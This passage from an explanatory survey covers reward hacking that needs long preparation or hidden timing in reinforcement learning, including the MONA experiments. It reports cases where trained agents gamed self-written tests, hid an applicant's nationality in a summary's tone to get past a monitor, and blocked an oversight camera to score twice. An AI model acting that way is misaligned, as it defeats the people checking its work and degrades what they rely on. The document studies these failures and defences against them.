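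Some kinds of influence pay only at middle horizons. Carroll and colleagues give an abstract example, which a phone game can illustrate. On any day that the game leaves a player alone, he rates it 1. If it pesters him, he rates it −10 on each of the first two days. By the third day he is hooked and rates it 9, but the appeal fades and his rating drops by 1 every day after that. The game chooses on the first day and can't change course. The total ratings are:

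| Days counted | Pester | Leave alone | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Leave alone |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Pester |
| 10 | 24 | 10 | Pester |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Pester |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Leave alone |

With a horizon of one day, the game can't hook the player. With a horizon of 2 to 5 days it can, but the good ratings don't yet make up for the bad ones. Pestering is the better choice for horizons of 6 to 15 days. From 16 days on, the later drop in the player's ratings outweighs the gains.

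*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example that doesn't involve influence. An agent chooses between a left branch that gives a reward of 10 immediately and a right branch that gives rewards over time. The left branch is better at very low and very high discount factors, and the right branch is better in between. This pattern is possible only if the right branch brings a gain and then a loss.

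The best choice can even keep alternating as the horizon grows. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing the person earns 1 at every step. Leaving the person alone earns slightly more than 0 on the first step, then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence therefore earns more in total when the horizon is an odd number of steps and slightly less when it is even.

They also prove a more general result for deterministic settings with two cognitive states, where a change in the person is permanent. If some policy earns a higher average reward after the change than any policy earns without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy will change the person. As with the conveyor loop, this happens because the preparation gives up a fixed amount of reward, while the extra reward keeps adding up.

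### Is a shorter horizon safer?

A common argument for short horizons is that they remove the incentive for slow exploits. The inequality supports this. With γ at 0, γ^d is 0 for any delay, so an exploit that needs even one unrewarded step can't beat the intended behaviour. *MONA* (2025) presents the choice as trading multi-step reward hacking for single-step reward hacking, and describes the single-step kind as easier to address.

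Carroll and colleagues agree that a shorter horizon can eliminate some kinds of influence. If changing a person takes ten steps, an agent can't do it within a five-step training episode. But a shorter horizon protects only against exploits that are rewarded late. Clickbait is rewarded immediately, and so were the false product claims made by the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues trained on instant ratings.

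The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If one step is a whole conversation, a chatbot with a horizon of one step can still flatter a user at the beginning and get a higher rating for it at the end.

The argument for longer horizons holds only if any harm eventually reduces the agent's own reward. A user disillusioned by clickbait clicks less, so a recommender that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it. If the harm fell instead on the user's family, whose reactions never affected the reward, a longer horizon wouldn't help.

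Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons to reduce clickbait, but they point out that the same change could allow a recommender to learn how to make its users addicted. With the figures for Bob and for clickbait, a system that looks exactly two steps ahead avoids both problems. But if clickbait remained profitable at horizons of up to four steps, every horizon would reward at least one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no change of horizon is guaranteed to remove all incentives for influence.

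Short horizons can also make an agent less useful. Suppose the sorting robot could spend d steps repairing the conveyor belt and then sort three parcels per step. The repair would yield exactly as much reward as the loop, so any discount factor that removed the robot's incentive to use the loop would also remove its incentive to make the repair.

### Finding an exploit that pays

All these calculations compare finished policies. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the reward functions and the ways they change are known. An agent still in training has to find the exploit before it can learn from the reward. It might find it by chance, by imitating examples or by reasoning.

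An agent that explores at random is unlikely to find an exploit that takes many steps to set up. In an example from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), an agent discovers what is in a chest only if it moves right at each of N steps. If it chooses randomly between two moves, it needs 2^N episodes on average. For 50 steps, that is more than a quadrillion episodes, while a systematic explorer needs at most 50. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a task in which every move along a chain carries a penalty of 1, so the agent also has to accept losses on the way to a reward.

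Suppose the sorting robot chooses at random between working on the loop and sorting, and that a single interruption ruins the loop. It would complete a 10-step loop about once in 1,024 attempts. A discount factor of 0.99 also makes a 109-step loop worthwhile, but the robot would complete one only about once in 6 × 10³² attempts. Raising the discount factor makes long exploits worthwhile without making them easier to find by chance. But if the robot could return to a half-built loop, it would finish a 10-step one after about 20 random steps. The chance of finding an exploit can therefore depend more on whether it survives interruptions than on its length.

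Many environments are easier than the worst case. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, analysed 155 deterministic games and grid worlds. In 104 of them, an agent could behave optimally by always picking the action that would bring the most reward if it acted at random afterwards. PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

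If an agent took one step toward building a long, fragile loop and then acted at random, it would almost never finish, so building looks worse than sorting. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon as, roughly, how many steps an agent must plan ahead before random play is good enough to judge what follows. For the fragile loop, the effective horizon would include most of the preparation steps.

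Examples can make an exploit much easier to find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept absurd answers, and one marked a lone opening brace correct on 63 percent of problems. But only 19 of the small model's 174,760 initial responses used a trick from any of 14 known families, and in three training runs without examples it exploited none of them within 300 steps.

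The experimenters then briefly fine-tuned the model to imitate sample answers that included the tricks. After this, it exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first trick to take over had the highest "exposure", which is how often the model initially produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right trick in only six of them.

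The tricks spread only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom earned a reward, so an accepted trick stood out from the other responses. This fits the inequality, in which a low reward for the intended behaviour favours the exploit. Each trick took only one response, so the experiment didn't test delay. For a slow exploit, the exposure would also have to include the chance that the agent completes every preparatory step.

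A model's initial hacking rate doesn't fully determine when hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks and found that a model with a higher initial rate could take longer to start hacking in half its attempts. The order of the problems and the learning rate also affected the timing, and more attempts per problem brought hacking on sooner. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one coding model's hacking rate on a separate set of problems rose from 4 percent to 41 percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

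A reasoning agent can read the files, make a plan and carry out a long preparation on its first attempt, without searching blindly. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more. Exploit attempts used 5 to 45 percent as much text as honest work on the same task, so even an exploit with many steps can be quicker than the honest work. But none of the exploit attempts earned any reward.

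Poor exploration can also keep an agent from finding the intended behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models in simple grid worlds settled on strategies that brought some reward before they had discovered the safe policy, and that reinforcement learning didn't correct this. Delayed rewards are harder to find, so an agent is more likely to miss the intended behaviour if it takes longer to bring reward than the exploit does.

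## Experiments on whether trained agents learn to keep time

Psychologists working with animals found the earliest evidence that a learner can pick up unstated reward timing. On a fixed-interval schedule, an animal gets food for its first lever press or key peck after a set time, such as 60 seconds, and that response restarts the interval. Nothing signals how much time has passed, and earlier responses have no effect. As *Marc Richelle (1930–2021) and the Study of Temporal Regulation of Behaviour* explains, the schedule requires no particular pattern of responses. Yet after a few hours, animals of most species respond faster and faster as the next reward approaches, often after a long pause following the previous one.

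The pattern takes time to form. *Effects of neonatal inhalation exposure to ultrafine carbon particles*, a study of mice on a 60-second schedule, tracked it with the quarter life, the time by which an animal has made a quarter of its presses in an interval. A mouse that presses at a steady rate has a quarter life of 15 seconds. Animals begin by pressing steadily, and their quarter life rises over repeated sessions as they press later in the interval. According to *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing*, the psychologists B. F. Skinner and Charles Ferster found that when the interval varies, animals tend to respond at a constant rate instead.

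### How a hidden deadline distorts learning

Pardo and colleagues brought the question of timing to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. In their Last Moment problem, jumping into a trap is worthwhile only on the final step, so an agent needs to know the remaining time to act well. They also built a gridworld in which a hidden deadline impairs learning even though the best behaviour doesn't depend on knowing the time.

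The agent starts in a random cell. It earns 50 points for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying in place, and the episode ends at a goal or after three steps. The best policy is to head for a goal if it is close enough and otherwise to stay put. An agent that goes straight to a goal always arrives in time if it starts within three moves of it and never does if it starts farther away, so it can choose what to do from its position.

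Pardo and colleagues used Q-learning to train two agents on this grid. One had a separate table of action values for each time step and easily learned the best policy. The other had a single table for all time steps, and it always set off for the closest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

The cause is bootstrapping, in which an agent updates its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. After a move that earns a reward r and leads to a state s′, the agent adjusts its estimate towards

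r + γv(s′),

where v(s′) is the estimated value of s′. If the episode ends with that move, nothing follows and the target is just r. An agent that can't see the time gets sometimes one target and sometimes the other for the same move from the same cell, so its estimate settles on an average. In this grid, a third of the moves are the last of their episode. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, the estimate becomes

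v(s) = ⅔ × (−1 + γ × v(best neighbouring cell)) + ⅓ × (−1).

A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. With γ at 0.99, the formula gives about 31 for a cell two moves from that goal, 20 for three moves and 12 for four. But no episode is long enough for the agent to reach the goal from four moves away. If it sets off from there, it receives only the penalties for moving, so the true value is negative.

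Methods that learn from the complete return of each episode don't bootstrap, so they avoid this particular error.

Larger networks have the same problem. Pardo and colleagues trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an input. On some walking tasks, the agent without the time input matched the other at first, then stopped improving. As it got better at staying upright, more of its episodes ended at the time limit rather than in a fall, so it received contradictory returns more often. When later rewards counted as much as early ones, its performance often collapsed. On a pole-balancing task, the agent with the time input learned that less reward remained as the end approached, while the agent without it learned a single average value for the whole episode.

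Pardo and colleagues offer two remedies, and the right one depends on the designer's aim. If the task ends at the deadline, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, much as a learner in a periodic MDP can add the phase to its state. Their example is a driver behind a queue of cars, nine places from an exit. Staying in the queue moves the driver forward half the time. Overtaking works 80 percent of the time, but 10 percent of attempts end in a collision. A PPO agent that received the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left. Without that input, PPO learned worse strategies, which varied with its random starting weights.

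If the time limit exists only to make training convenient, the agent should bootstrap there as though the episode had continued. It then uses r + γv(s′) at time limits too, and r alone only at real endings, such as a fall. In the gridworld, an agent trained this way always headed for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

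The second remedy, bootstrapping at the cut-off, also makes old experience more useful. Many agents learn from stored records of earlier steps, but the states in which episodes run out of time depend on the policy the agent was following at the time. In another gridworld, learning got much worse as the store grew, but bootstrapping at the cut-off almost removed the effect.

Neither remedy requires the agent to infer timing, because one supplies the time and the other removes the deadline from the agent's objective. Pardo and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network could partly make up for a missing clock. They also note that agents without a clock often do fairly well, perhaps because something else they observe, such as the distance they have travelled, changes with time.

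### Timing an interval with and without memory

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found an agent that used distance travelled as a clock. They adapted a task that neuroscientists had used with people and monkeys. The agent controls the direction of its gaze on a simulated screen. It looks at a central cross and sees a red flash, then later a yellow one. It must then let the same amount of time pass before it looks at a target. The interval between the flashes varies at random from 10 to 100 frames, or about 0.2 to 1.7 seconds. The agent earns a reward if its own interval is close enough to that one, but it isn't told to match them.

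The version of the agent with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a common kind of recurrent network, became almost perfectly accurate. It also reproduced intervals it had not been trained on, including some outside the trained range, so it had learned more than a list of ten durations. A summary of the activity of the network's units behaved like a kind of counter. It rose steadily from the red flash to the yellow one, then fell back to its starting level over the same length of time.

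The other version was feedforward, so it had no internal state to carry from one frame to the next. It also learned the task, but it learned more slowly and was less accurate. Its intervals varied more, especially the long ones. It made the shortest intervals too long and the longest too short, as people tend to, and it did less well on intervals it hadn't been trained on.

The agent without memory kept time by moving its gaze. After the red flash, its gaze followed a fixed path, so where it was looking showed how much time had passed. At the yellow flash, its gaze turned onto another path, which brought it to the target at about the right moment. Both paths were longer when the interval was longer. A person could time a pause the same way by walking down a corridor until a bell rang and then walking back. Deverett and colleagues compare the agent's strategy with an earlier experiment in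 which rats learned to time an interval by making a stereotyped sequence of movements that filled it.

The recurrent agent learned the task just as well when the researchers gave its LSTM random weights and never trained them. The untrained LSTM's state probably still changed over time in a consistent way, and the trained layers around it could learn to read that state. The researchers also cut the stretches of experience used to assign credit for rewards from 100 steps to 10, far shorter than most of the intervals. The feedforward agent then did much worse, but the recurrent agent, whose memory still trained over 100 steps, did not.

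A parcel robot with no clock or memory could use the same trick, with its movement taking the place of memory. If it could see where it was, it could walk a five-step circuit and work only at the spot it reaches when the inspector arrives.

### A rhythm inside the network

The flashes in Deverett and colleagues' task show the agent how long to wait, which a hidden reward schedule does not do. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a task closer to such a schedule.

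The agent watches a video one frame at a time and chooses between two actions, "Go" and "Interval". If the target is four steps, it receives a reward of 1 for choosing "Interval" on every fourth frame. It loses 1 each time it chooses "Interval" at the wrong time or misses a fourth frame. An episode has 20 frames, so the maximum total reward is 5. The agent has to discover the period from its rewards. The researchers trained separate PPO agents, each with an LSTM, for targets of two, three, four and five steps, and all of them learned the task.

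Theorems about periodic rewards do not show whether ordinary training would lead a recurrent network to a well-timed policy. Here it did, at least for short cycles. The parcel robot's exploit requires a similar skill.

The researchers found that the activity of the LSTM units in the agent with a four-step target rose and fell once every four steps. The units that most strongly favoured the "Interval" action had the largest swings and peaked on the rewarded frames. In another version of the task, the timing began only after a red frame, which appeared at an unpredictable point in the video. The units had small swings at unrelated frequencies before the red frame and large swings at roughly the target frequency after it.

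To find out whether the agent took its timing from the pictures, the researchers tested it on other videos. It scored 5.00 out of 5 on a blank or frozen video, between 4.59 and 4.99 on ordinary videos, and 4.35 on a sequence of random frames. The oscillations persisted in every case, so the agent had an internal way of keeping time that didn't depend on the video's content.

The evidence that the agent used the oscillations to keep time is weaker. An agent that chooses the same action on every fourth step produces an output that repeats every four steps, and the units that drive this output will probably repeat as well. We would therefore expect a correlation between large swings and strong influence on the action under many timing mechanisms. The researchers didn't run the more direct test of silencing the oscillating units to see whether the agent lost its timing.

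Agents trained from the start on a blank, frozen or random video failed to learn the task. The researchers conclude that the agent needs coherent changes in its input to develop a clock, though it can later keep time without them.

Networks can keep time in more than one way. Deverett and colleagues' LSTM counted up and down. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Lin, Huang and Richards, 2023) reports two other kinds of unit in recurrent agents: "time cells", which are active at particular moments, and "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls.

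### Cooking with a hidden timer

In *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) built timing tasks to compare different kinds of agent. The tasks take place in a small kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. The agent puts an onion in an oven, which starts a hidden timer, and later collects the soup and delivers it to a counter for a reward of 1.

The researchers trained PPO agents with three types of network: a convolutional network (CNN), which has no memory; an LSTM; and a continuous-time recurrent neural network (CTRNN), whose design is closer to biology. The recurrent networks had 8, 125 or 256 memory units.

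The basic task follows the fixed-interval schedule from the animal experiments. The agent can't take the soup out before a target time, but trying too early has no penalty. It also gets the same reward if it collects the soup late, apart from the effect of discounting. It therefore doesn't need to keep time, because it can simply try the oven at every step until the soup comes out. The CNN did almost exactly that, while the larger recurrent networks tended to wait. This table shows the average time at which three of the agents began their final, unbroken run of attempts to collect the soup:

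| Network | Target of 6 steps | Target of 12 steps | Target of 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| CTRNN, 256 units | 4.6 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| LSTM, 256 units | 5.9 | 12.0 | 23.7 |

The recurrent agents waited even though waiting earned them nothing extra, possibly because a recurrent network can distinguish the steps of the wait. Training can then strengthen the action that collected the soup mainly at the step where it worked. A CNN agent standing beside the oven gets the same input at every step, so training strengthens that action for the whole wait. If so, an agent with memory can learn the timing of a reward as a side effect of ordinary training.

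But the measure may overstate how well the recurrent agents kept time. It ignores an early attempt if the agent then does something else, so an agent that alternated between trying the oven and moving around would also appear to have waited. The other tasks provide firmer evidence because their rewards depend on timing.

In the temporal bisection task, the oven runs for either a short or a long time and then signals that the soup is ready. The agent must deliver the soup to one counter after the short time and to another after the long one. Of the runs that learned to deliver soup at all, 98 to 100 percent succeeded at the timing with the larger LSTMs, 75 to 94 percent with the larger CTRNNs and 8 percent with the CNN. When the researchers tested times between the short and the long one, the larger recurrent agents shifted gradually from one counter to the other as the time increased, without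 more training.

The CNN did poorly, even though Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent succeeded. One reason may be that the kitchen is a grid of at most 15 cells, so an agent there has far fewer distinct positions to mark time with than one that can move its gaze around a screen.

In the multi-timer task, the agent can take the soup out at any time but gets the full reward only for taking it out at the right time. A signal on the oven shows which of several target times applies, and the researchers added the targets one by one as training progressed. When agents were allowed to be a step or two early, 83 percent of the CTRNN runs and 42 percent of the LSTM runs mastered five targets. When the timing had to be exact, no CTRNN run mastered any target, while 63 percent of the LSTM runs mastered at least one.

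In the version that allowed some leeway, the third and fourth target intervals needed no more training than the ones before them. But in the median successful run, the fifth took 20 times as many training steps as the fourth for the CTRNN, and 33 times as many for the LSTM. Pednekar and colleagues investigated whether agents would learn a flexible way of timing that made each new interval easier to learn, but found no conclusive evidence that they did.

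Agents also had more trouble with timers they hadn't started. In a task with several ovens, the agent starts one and the others come on at random times. Recurrent agents succeeded in 79 percent of the timing tests with two ovens but in about a quarter with three. With three, they did best on the oven they had started. When all three ovens started together, 56 percent of runs mastered the task, but when the starts were staggered, none did. An agent doesn't start an inspector's schedule either, although a regular schedule would be easier to follow than random starts.

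These networks were small and trained for at most 1.75 million steps, on intervals of at most 32 steps, so their failures are weak evidence about what larger agents could do.

### From keeping time to exploiting it

Each of these studies includes an agent whose behaviour fits the timing of its task. It is less clear what happens when the timing rule changes. Deverett and colleagues' recurrent agent adjusts to new intervals immediately, but the flashes show it each interval and the rule for earning a reward stays the same. The agents in the bisection task can likewise watch how long the oven runs. The agents in the video task each learned one fixed period, and the researchers didn't move the reward from every fourth frame to every fifth after training. After such a change, an agent that had learned only a four-step rhythm would continue with it and lose reward, whereas one that could detect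 the change would adjust. In the multi-timer task, agents learned new target times through further training.

None of the experiments shows an agent using hidden timing against its designer's aim. In most of them, the designers wanted accurate timing and rewarded it. Hopper's dive at the end of its run could count as an exploit, but that agent received the remaining time as an input and didn't have to infer it.

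The same training could produce an exploit if the designer wanted different behavior. Suppose that choosing "Interval" in the video task meant checking a frame for faults, and that the designer wanted the agent to check every frame. If the rewards stayed the same, the agent would still learn to check one frame in four, because it is trained only on the rewards.

However, the video task gives the agent an unusually strong incentive to learn the timing. Over 20 frames with a target of four, an agent that always chose "Interval" would lose 10 and one that never chose it would lose 5. The parcel robot can earn 5 per cycle by working all the time, so it might keep doing that and never discover the schedule. Of these experiments, Chronocooked's fixed-interval task is the closest to the robot's situation, because agents could earn the reward without keeping time. The larger recurrent networks appear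 to have learned the timing anyway, but their waiting did not harm the designer's aim.

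## Experiments on exploits that need several steps or long delays

In some studies, unlike in the timekeeping experiments, an early action sets up a larger reward later, and taking that reward defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers planted most of these exploits, so the results show how training responds to them but provide little evidence of how often they arise on their own.

The most direct tests are in *MONA*, where Google DeepMind researchers tried a training method of the same name ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They call an exploit multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary for the reward and none of them is enough alone.

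### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

If only immediate reward counted, the warehouse robot would have no reason to build the loop that rescans its parcels, but it would have no reason to repair the conveyor belt either. MONA also trains on one step at a time, but it adds an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. For an action a in state s, the agent maximises

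r_now(s, a) + r_approval(s, a).

Suppose sorting a parcel earns 1 immediately. If the overseer gives each step of repair work an approval of 2, the robot repairs the belt, even though the repair hasn't earned anything yet. If the overseer sees no use in bending the belt and gives it 0, the robot keeps sorting, however many scans the loop would have produced. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the loop as cheating. But if bending the belt looks like a repair, the overseer may approve it, and the robot will then build the loop.

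The overseer has to base its approval on the action itself, because approval based on what happened next would let the scans affect the reward again.

The paper uses a diagram of which quantities influence which others to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not any later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but not by preparing a deception that would benefit it later.

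Training on one step doesn't have to make the agent less capable if the approval is good enough. If the overseer's estimates equal the future reward under the best possible policy, the agent learns that policy. If they equal the future reward under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. However, these guarantees concern the reward the agent is trained on, so an overseer who predicted the number of scans perfectly and cared about nothing else would approve the conveyor loop.

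### Tests that are too easy

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The code earned up to 1 point, depending on the share of the model's own tests it passed, and lost 0.002 points per character. For typical answers, this deduction was 0.2 to 1 point, so it could cancel the entire reward for passing every test.

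The planted exploit was to write correct but trivial tests and then trivial code. Writing trivial tests did not reduce the agent's reward, because a trivial test can be just as correct as a demanding one.

Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They trained it ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The code's score reinforced both the code and the tests written before it under ordinary training, but only the code under MONA.

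Both versions improved over the first 300 to 400 training steps, but the ordinary version was already writing narrower tests. For a function that capitalises the first and last letters of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary version was clearly exploiting the reward. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA version wrote code that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary version usually repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant.

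Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, as judged by high-quality tests that the model never saw. The researchers confirmed that both versions tried the exploit during training, so MONA didn't succeed merely because its model never came across it.

The exploit fits the order of measurement and harms the true objective. The prompt for writing tests doesn't mention that they will later decide the code's score, so the model had to learn that link from the rewards. But the researchers didn't change the rule after training, for example by replacing the model's trivial tests with demanding ones before it wrote the code. A model that had learned to take advantage of easy tests might then have gone back to writing proper code, while one that had learned to write trivial code would have failed.

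### A message hidden in the tone

In the second experiment, Gemini processed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, and a monitor deducted up to 1 point if the summary alluded to the applicant's nationality. Gemini then read only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application. It earned 1 point if its decision matched the correct label and lost 1 point otherwise.

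The researchers designed the data so that a model could score higher by using the applicant's nationality. Every application labelled "accept" came from a Welsh applicant and every one labelled "reject" from an English applicant. Whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the label only 70 percent of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points for its decisions, while one that used it could average 1.

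The model scored more than 0.4 after ordinary training, even though the monitor's deductions averaged less than 0.002. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, the same teacher, whose income barely exceeded her expenses, was Welsh in one version and English in the other. The summary of the Welsh version noted a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the summary of the English version said the slim margin "needs careful consideration".

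To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in test applications. The ordinary model's reward fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed at about 0.4. The only reward the MONA model had missed was therefore the part that depended on nationality.

A gloomy summary might sway any reader, so this could have been a one-step exploit. To test this, the researchers had a fixed copy of Gemini make the decisions from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the tone alone accounted for most of the gain. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy because it had also learned to read its own hints. The coordinated exploit had developed from a simpler one that already earned reward. Multi-step exploits that can develop this way are easier to find than the conveyor loop, which earns no reward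 until it is complete.

The model probably concealed nationality because it already tended not to mention it before training, rather than in response to the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone.

### Blocking the camera

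Both language-model tasks had only two steps. To study longer preparation, the researchers used *Camera Dropbox*, a puzzle on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes into the hole.

The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The second box would offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, so the exploit increases the total reward whenever the agent has time to finish it.

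The researchers calculated the best behaviour for agents that looked between 1 and 50 steps ahead. They set the approval to the expected future score of a policy that did the task as intended. The agent that looked one step ahead, which is MONA, didn't block the camera. Agents that looked further ahead used the exploit from more starting positions.

In another version, the boxes were partly see-through, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the exploit required, the longer the agent's horizon could be without the agent using it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the break-even delay, and its result is consistent with that idea. Enlarging the grid made much less difference, because it lengthened the intended behaviour as well as the exploit.

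Agents also needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the researchers added noise to the approval, and they needed one to do the task at all when there was no approval.

These agents didn't discover the exploit through experience, because the calculation uses the full rules of the game. In a separate test, the researchers trained neural networks by trial and error with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from their published data:

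| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath reproduced the calculated version of the experiment, but his figures for trained networks come from the original runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

The DeepMind researchers also started MONA training from a network that always used the exploit. This network learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as a new network. MONA therefore changes which behaviour training reinforces, as well as what the agent tries.

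Camera Dropbox shows an agent preparing an exploit over many steps, but it doesn't involve hidden timing. The agent sees the whole board, including whether a box is blocking the camera, so it doesn't need to remember anything or keep time.

### Where MONA falls short

An overseer might try to improve its approval by simulating what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers based the approval for each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the exploit returned because the simulation made the approval for each summary depend on the later reward. The model learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the rewarded decision.

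Heath, an independent researcher, tested whether classifiers could learn to give suitable approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained one to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

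The lack of hacking here is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes the task may not be able to complete the exploit either. The second classifier also has to learn to recognise hacking, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because its overseer doesn't need to.

The DeepMind researchers also point out that MONA can't prevent an exploit that fits within a single step. In the coding task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. They add that training may produce the first part of a longer exploit if that part happens to earn a high reward for other reasons.

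Another drawback is that a MONA agent won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

One of their experiments failed because ordinary training didn't find the exploit. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private spending limit. Each model had the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both would have gained by taking turns to win for a penny. The models tried many ways to cooperate, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. Their rewards rose when they cooperated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits,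 which is also what they did under MONA. The researchers blame the long episodes and having both models change at once during training.

### When a short-sighted learner acts far-sighted

MONA assumes that training on immediate reward makes a learner ignore later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already found cases where it doesn't. They were concerned about recommender systems, which can improve their accuracy either by predicting clicks better or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Designers may hope that a system trained only on immediate accuracy will ignore the second option.

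They built two small tests of this assumption. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 0.5 points now and adds 1 point on the next step:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent's reward depends partly on its previous move, which it can't see. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is worthwhile if the discount factor is above 0.5. The experimenters set it to 0 and wanted the agent to defect.

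In the other test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, so the best prediction for both is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other exactly 0 on the next step. Such a prediction adds more than 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces the error on the next step.

Learners trained on immediate results almost always behaved as intended in both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' learning rates. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts how the learners in an inner loop learn.

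Each learner still trained only on immediate results, but large populations often failed the tests. In the dilemma, an agent that happened to cooperate benefited from its own earlier cooperation, so it looked better than the others and the outer loop copied it. Larger populations and more frequent copying made failure more common. An engineer who runs many versions of a system for a month and keeps the best one might be selecting in a similar way, though the paper doesn't test this.

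Some populations failed even when the outer loop looked at only one step at a time. An agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating a step ago, so cooperation and high rewards tend to appear together. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. In three of the five runs they show, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It mostly saw defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5, and cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, so cooperation looked better than it was.

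This confusion depends on the agent not seeing its previous move. If it could see that move, it would compare the two rewards within each row of the table, where defecting is always better by 0.5. The Q-learning agent behaved as though it had a longer horizon because it couldn't tell which of its moves had earned the reward, not because it had worked out the rule and planned around it.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and an interval of one step they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also tests whether the learned behaviour depends on the link between a learner's action and its own later reward,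 because it breaks that link. The results show that it does, but only for learners trained with swapping.

They also simulated a news recommender. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses a top article, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article on a topic always increases that type of user's interest in the topic. Users become more likely to return if they like what they see and less likely if they don't. The experimenters built in these effects, so the recommender changes its audience even without an outer loop. They wanted to know whether population-based training would increase the change.

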